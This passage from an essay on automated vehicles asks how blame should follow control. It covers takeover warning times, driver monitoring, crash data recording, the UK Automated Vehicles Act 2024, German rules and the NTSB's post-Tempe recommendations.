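The prediction that society will punish operators may be wrong. Devitt herself notes that the law allows unintended civilian deaths in pursuit of a military objective, and that it is very hard to prove that someone meant to kill civilians. An older case also counts against the prediction. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US military's investigation found that the ship's automated combat system had worked properly and that crew members under stress had misread its information.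 Yet the Navy punished nobody, and the captain later received a medal.

Moral injury does not depend on punishment, so operators could suffer it even if everyone else excused them. But Devitt also thinks operators may become detached from what the system does. The drone overseers who had only one available action felt less responsible for the crash, which gives that possibility some support. An AI that leaves operators little choice might therefore spare them some guilt, but it could also make them less careful about whom they harm.

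## What would keep blame in line with control?

The HAVEit engineers' rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability suggests three ways to bring blame in line with control. Designers can give the person more control or build a machine that does not need the person, and lawmakers can move liability to whoever has control. Companies and regulators have tried all three, but seldom in a way that shows how well they work.

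### Warnings, displays and practice

The best-known rule on warnings is UN Regulation No. 157, an international standard for cars that keep their lane without supervision. It requires that drivers have at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a British call for evidence. That is twice as long as the shorter warning in Gold and colleagues' simulator.

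At 120 km/h, a car covers 333 metres in 10 seconds. Engineers can give a driver 10 seconds' warning of the end of a motorway, which is on the map, but hardly ever of an animal running into the road. The car therefore has to handle sudden hazards itself while it waits for the driver. Under Britain's planned rules, it must keep driving safely and legally until the warning time runs out. A long minimum warning is expensive mainly because the car must be able to handle so much without the driver.

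A ten-second warning would have been too short for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study to take control. The British government has not chosen a minimum warning time, and has asked whether it should depend on the situation or the driver. A draft UN regulation on automated driving sets no minimum either, and would leave manufacturers to justify the times they choose. That would allow for the difference between a slow shuttle and a fast car, but it would also leave the case for a short warning to be made by a manufacturer that wants one.

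What drivers do before the request also matters. The British rules would let them use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the request comes, but not a phone. Zhang and colleagues' findings on handheld devices support that distinction.

A good display shows which mode the car is in and what it currently cannot handle. This should reduce mode confusion. A message that the measured speeds disagreed might have helped the crew of Flight 447. But knowing a system's limits is often not enough, as the test-track experiment showed. Every extra message also makes the others harder to notice, which was part of the trouble at Three Mile Island.

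Practice helps with skill more than with attention. In 2013, the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often and adopted a rule requiring airlines to provide simulator training in full stalls by 2019. Simulator time is expensive, and it is hard to make private drivers practise. The Department for Transport has asked whether they should have special training and how often they should repeat it. Drivers in experiments improved after a single takeover, so even a short session might help, although nobody knows how long the benefit would last.

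A second operator in a test car can watch both the road and the first operator, at the cost of another salary. No trial has compared crash rates with one and two operators, and a second person does not always prevent a crash, since Flight 447 crashed with two copilots aboard.

### Certifying the person and the machine together

Elish asks how certification could consider the interaction between people and machines, not just the autopilot. She leaves this question to future research and does not describe a test.

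One could base such a test on the takeover experiments. Ordinary drivers would use the car until they were used to it, and the automation would then fail without warning. The manufacturer would pass only if nearly all the drivers coped, whatever their average reaction time. If 1 driver in 100 would crash, the chance that *n* drivers all cope is 0.99 to the power of *n*. This falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299, so a manufacturer would need 299 successes and no failures to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of drivers would crash. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment would have fallen far short of this standard.

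Testing 299 people for each type of failure would be slow and expensive, and a software update could make the results outdated. The failure would also have to be realistic, unlike the one in Boeing's simulator tests. Even a good test could not reproduce a year of uneventful driving.

The idea is still useful because it would make a manufacturer prove that people can do what the manual requires. Gaube and colleagues similarly propose judging AI oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

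### When nobody takes over

A minimal risk manoeuvre protects the driver who does not respond. Under Regulation No. 157, the car must bring itself to a safe stop if the driver has not taken over within the 10 seconds. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h waits the full time and then brakes at a moderate 4 m/s². It needs another 8.3 seconds and 139 metres to stop, so it drives itself for about 18 seconds and 470 metres after the takeover request.

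Stopping automatically has its own dangers, especially in a motorway lane with fast traffic behind. But in the earlier example of 100 hard hazards, it would still be safer than a handover if it led to fewer than 40 crashes.

Google went further and gave up on handovers. It had let employees commute in its test cars, and recordings showed some putting on make-up or falling asleep. In 2014, it presented a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. Elish cites a *New York Times* report of February 2016 for the company's decision. That month, NHTSA told Google that it would regard the self-driving system, rather than any occupant, as the driver under federal vehicle standards.

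A car with no one at the wheel has no driver to blame. But the company must keep its cars away from conditions they cannot handle, so it can serve fewer places and cannot easily sell the system to private owners, who expect to drive anywhere. The cars also still rely on remote assistants, who can give wrong answers.

### Watching the driver

Driver monitoring can restore attention, but it also produces evidence against the driver. Sensors in the steering wheel are poor at restoring attention. The NTSB calls this method inadequate in its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, and the crashes of Teslas into emergency vehicles support that judgment.

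A camera that follows the eyes is better, but it also has to add up short looks away from the road. Most of Vasquez's looks down in the three minutes before the Tempe crash lasted less than three seconds, so a system that responded only to longer looks would have missed them. According to its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the NTSB recommended in 2026 that NHTSA require all new Level 2 cars to have monitoring that counts such looks. The system should also distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held between their eyes and the road. NHTSA (2020) had answered an earlier recommendation on monitoring by promising more research before it considered any action.

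Gaze data are better evidence against a driver than for one. A long look at the floor is good proof of inattention, but a driver can watch the road, as the test-track drivers did, without understanding what is happening.

The same records can count against the company, as Tesla's log of George McGee's strikeouts did. A system that records inattention but does little about it collects evidence and leaves the risk in place. If the car slows down or locks the driver out of the automation for a drive or two, the driver has a reason and a chance to change. These measures will annoy customers, and cameras pointed at people's faces raise privacy concerns, so companies have reasons to keep the monitoring weak.

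### What should a crash record contain?

Crash recorders could settle many disputes over who was in control, but what they store varies widely. The NTSB complains that American rules still do not require cars to record how their automation was working. In 2026, it asked NHTSA to make new Level 2 cars record at least whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave, and any faults. It also wants these cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes, after finding that Ford had no way to learn of one crash in San Antonio and another in Philadelphia.

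Since 2017, German law has required cars with conditional automation to store the time and place whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The owner must share the data with others who need it for a legal claim over a crash.

Those minimum lists would show that a warning sounded and nobody responded, but not whether anyone could have. A fair record would have to help answer several other questions.

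| What investigators need to know | What the record should hold | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Who was driving, and how that changed | The mode at each moment, and whether a deliberate action, an accidental touch or a fault ended it | Accidental overrides of Tesla's Autosteer |
| What the system had detected | When it detected the hazard, how it classed it and when it gave a warning | Tempe: detection at 5.6 seconds, alert at 0.2 |
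| What the person could see, and for how long | Video, the car's position and the lighting, checked against a visit to the site | Tempe: the video was darker than the street |
| Whether the person was attentive | Direction of gaze as well as hands on the wheel | Teslas that hit emergency vehicles |
| What the company already knew | Earlier warnings to the driver and similar failures in other cars | McGee's 23 strikeouts |

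The third row is the most likely to be missing, because a car's camera does not capture a scene the way a person sees it. It also matters most for blame. If a hazard was visible for eight seconds, the driver probably should have avoided it, even without a warning. But if it was visible for only one second, even a perfect record of who was formally driving will be almost no help in deciding who was at fault.

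Both sides also need access to the record, without having to hire an expert as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* did.

### Who is responsible before the warning runs out?

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the clearest attempt to move criminal liability away from a person without control. It creates the "user-in-charge", someone who sits in a position to drive while an authorised system drives the car. That person is not criminally liable for how the car drives. They must still be awake, sober and licensed, and they lose the protection if they tamper with the car to use the system where it is not authorised.

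Suppose the car issues a takeover request with a 10-second limit. If it runs a red light after six seconds and the person has not yet taken control, the person is immune. After 10 seconds the immunity ends, and the person becomes responsible for how the car drives, even if they haven't touched the controls. They are not responsible, however, if the offence happens because the car did not deal safely with their failure to respond, which its authorisation required it to do.

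A person who takes over after three seconds becomes the driver at once. They are still protected if an offence results from something the car did beforehand, unless their own driving then falls below what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A court could count the confusion of the first few seconds as part of the circumstances, or it could expect the standard of someone who had been driving all along. The second reading would recreate the moral crumple zone for people who respond quickly, while those who sat still would keep their full immunity for another seven seconds. It would be odd for the law to favour waiting, even if few people would calculate this in an emergency.

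Another weakness is that the person has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the warning time had not run out. Both facts are in the car's data, so the immunity depends on access to that data. But if the person claims that the car failed to handle their lack of response safely, they need only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

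The company behind the system, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives. Regulators will be able to fine it or withdraw its authorisation, and prosecutors can charge it with misleading regulators about safety or ignoring their notices. These charges are not equivalent to causing death by dangerous driving, so the Act removes more blame from the person than it places on the company. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer pays victims when a car driving itself causes a crash, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

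These protections are not yet in force, but the government aims to implement the whole framework in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. In autumn 2026, the trade association techUK reported that Parliament still had to approve the safety principles for self-driving cars and that the remaining consultation would come around the turn of the year. The draft principles do not cover the safety of the handover.

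Germany's rules, in place since 2017, require more of the driver than Britain's. The person legally remains the driver while the system is driving. They may turn away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay, either when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer handle the driving. The law sets no fixed time limit, so a driver who ignores a request for nine seconds has arguably already broken the duty, whereas in Britain the same person would still be immune. Because German drivers must also notice obvious circumstances, they could be blamed even if the system never requested a takeover.

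Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system approved under Regulation No. 157, in Germany in 2022. The company said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while driving, if the driver had met their duties. This was a welcome contrast with Tesla's position, but the promise is narrower than it sounds. A manufacturer is often liable for a defective product anyway, a company's statement does not bind a prosecutor, and the condition about duties still leaves open how quickly the driver should have responded. No court is known to have tested the promise.

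| | Request made, time still running | Time expired, no response | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Act | Person immune for the way the car drives | Person responsible, unless the car failed to deal with this safely | Passed, but not yet in operation |
| German law | Person must take over without undue delay | Person has broken the duty | In force |
| Mercedes-Benz | Company accepts responsibility for the system's driving | Depends on whether the driver met their duties | Company policy, untested in court |

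Mercedes reportedly left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class in early 2026 because of weak demand and high costs. The NTSB's overview, updated that April, describes current consumer cars as offering only driver assistance and partial automation. If carmakers concentrate on Level 2 systems, which leave the driver responsible throughout, the rules that protect Level 3 drivers will cover very few people.

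### What happened to the recommendations after Tempe?

The NTSB made six recommendations after the Tempe crash, in letters dated December 2019. They focused on the safety of testing rather than who should be liable. The table gives their status in April 2026.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require developers to submit a safety self-assessment for road tests | Open, response unacceptable |
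| NHTSA | Evaluate these reports, including how developers monitor their operators | Open, response unacceptable |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting a response |
| Arizona | Have experts review each application before issuing a permit | Open, awaiting a response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell all states about the crash and urge them to adopt similar rules | Closed in December 2020 |
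| Uber | Complete its safety management system | Closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought the unit |

The first two would have made every developer explain in advance how it would keep its safety drivers attentive. NHTSA (2020) declined to require the reports. It replied that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that a voluntary approach was "the best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, committee members at a congressional hearing in late 2019 had pointed out that only 17 of nearly 80 developers testing on public roads had submitted a report.

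NHTSA had a point about evaluation, because a report nobody knows how to judge can become a formality. But it could have required developers to describe how they monitored operators without first agreeing on a measure of how safely the cars drove. The Eno Center notes that agencies also refuse the NTSB's recommendations for a more general reason, which is that they have to weigh the costs and benefits of a new safety rule, while the NTSB can recommend one without doing so.
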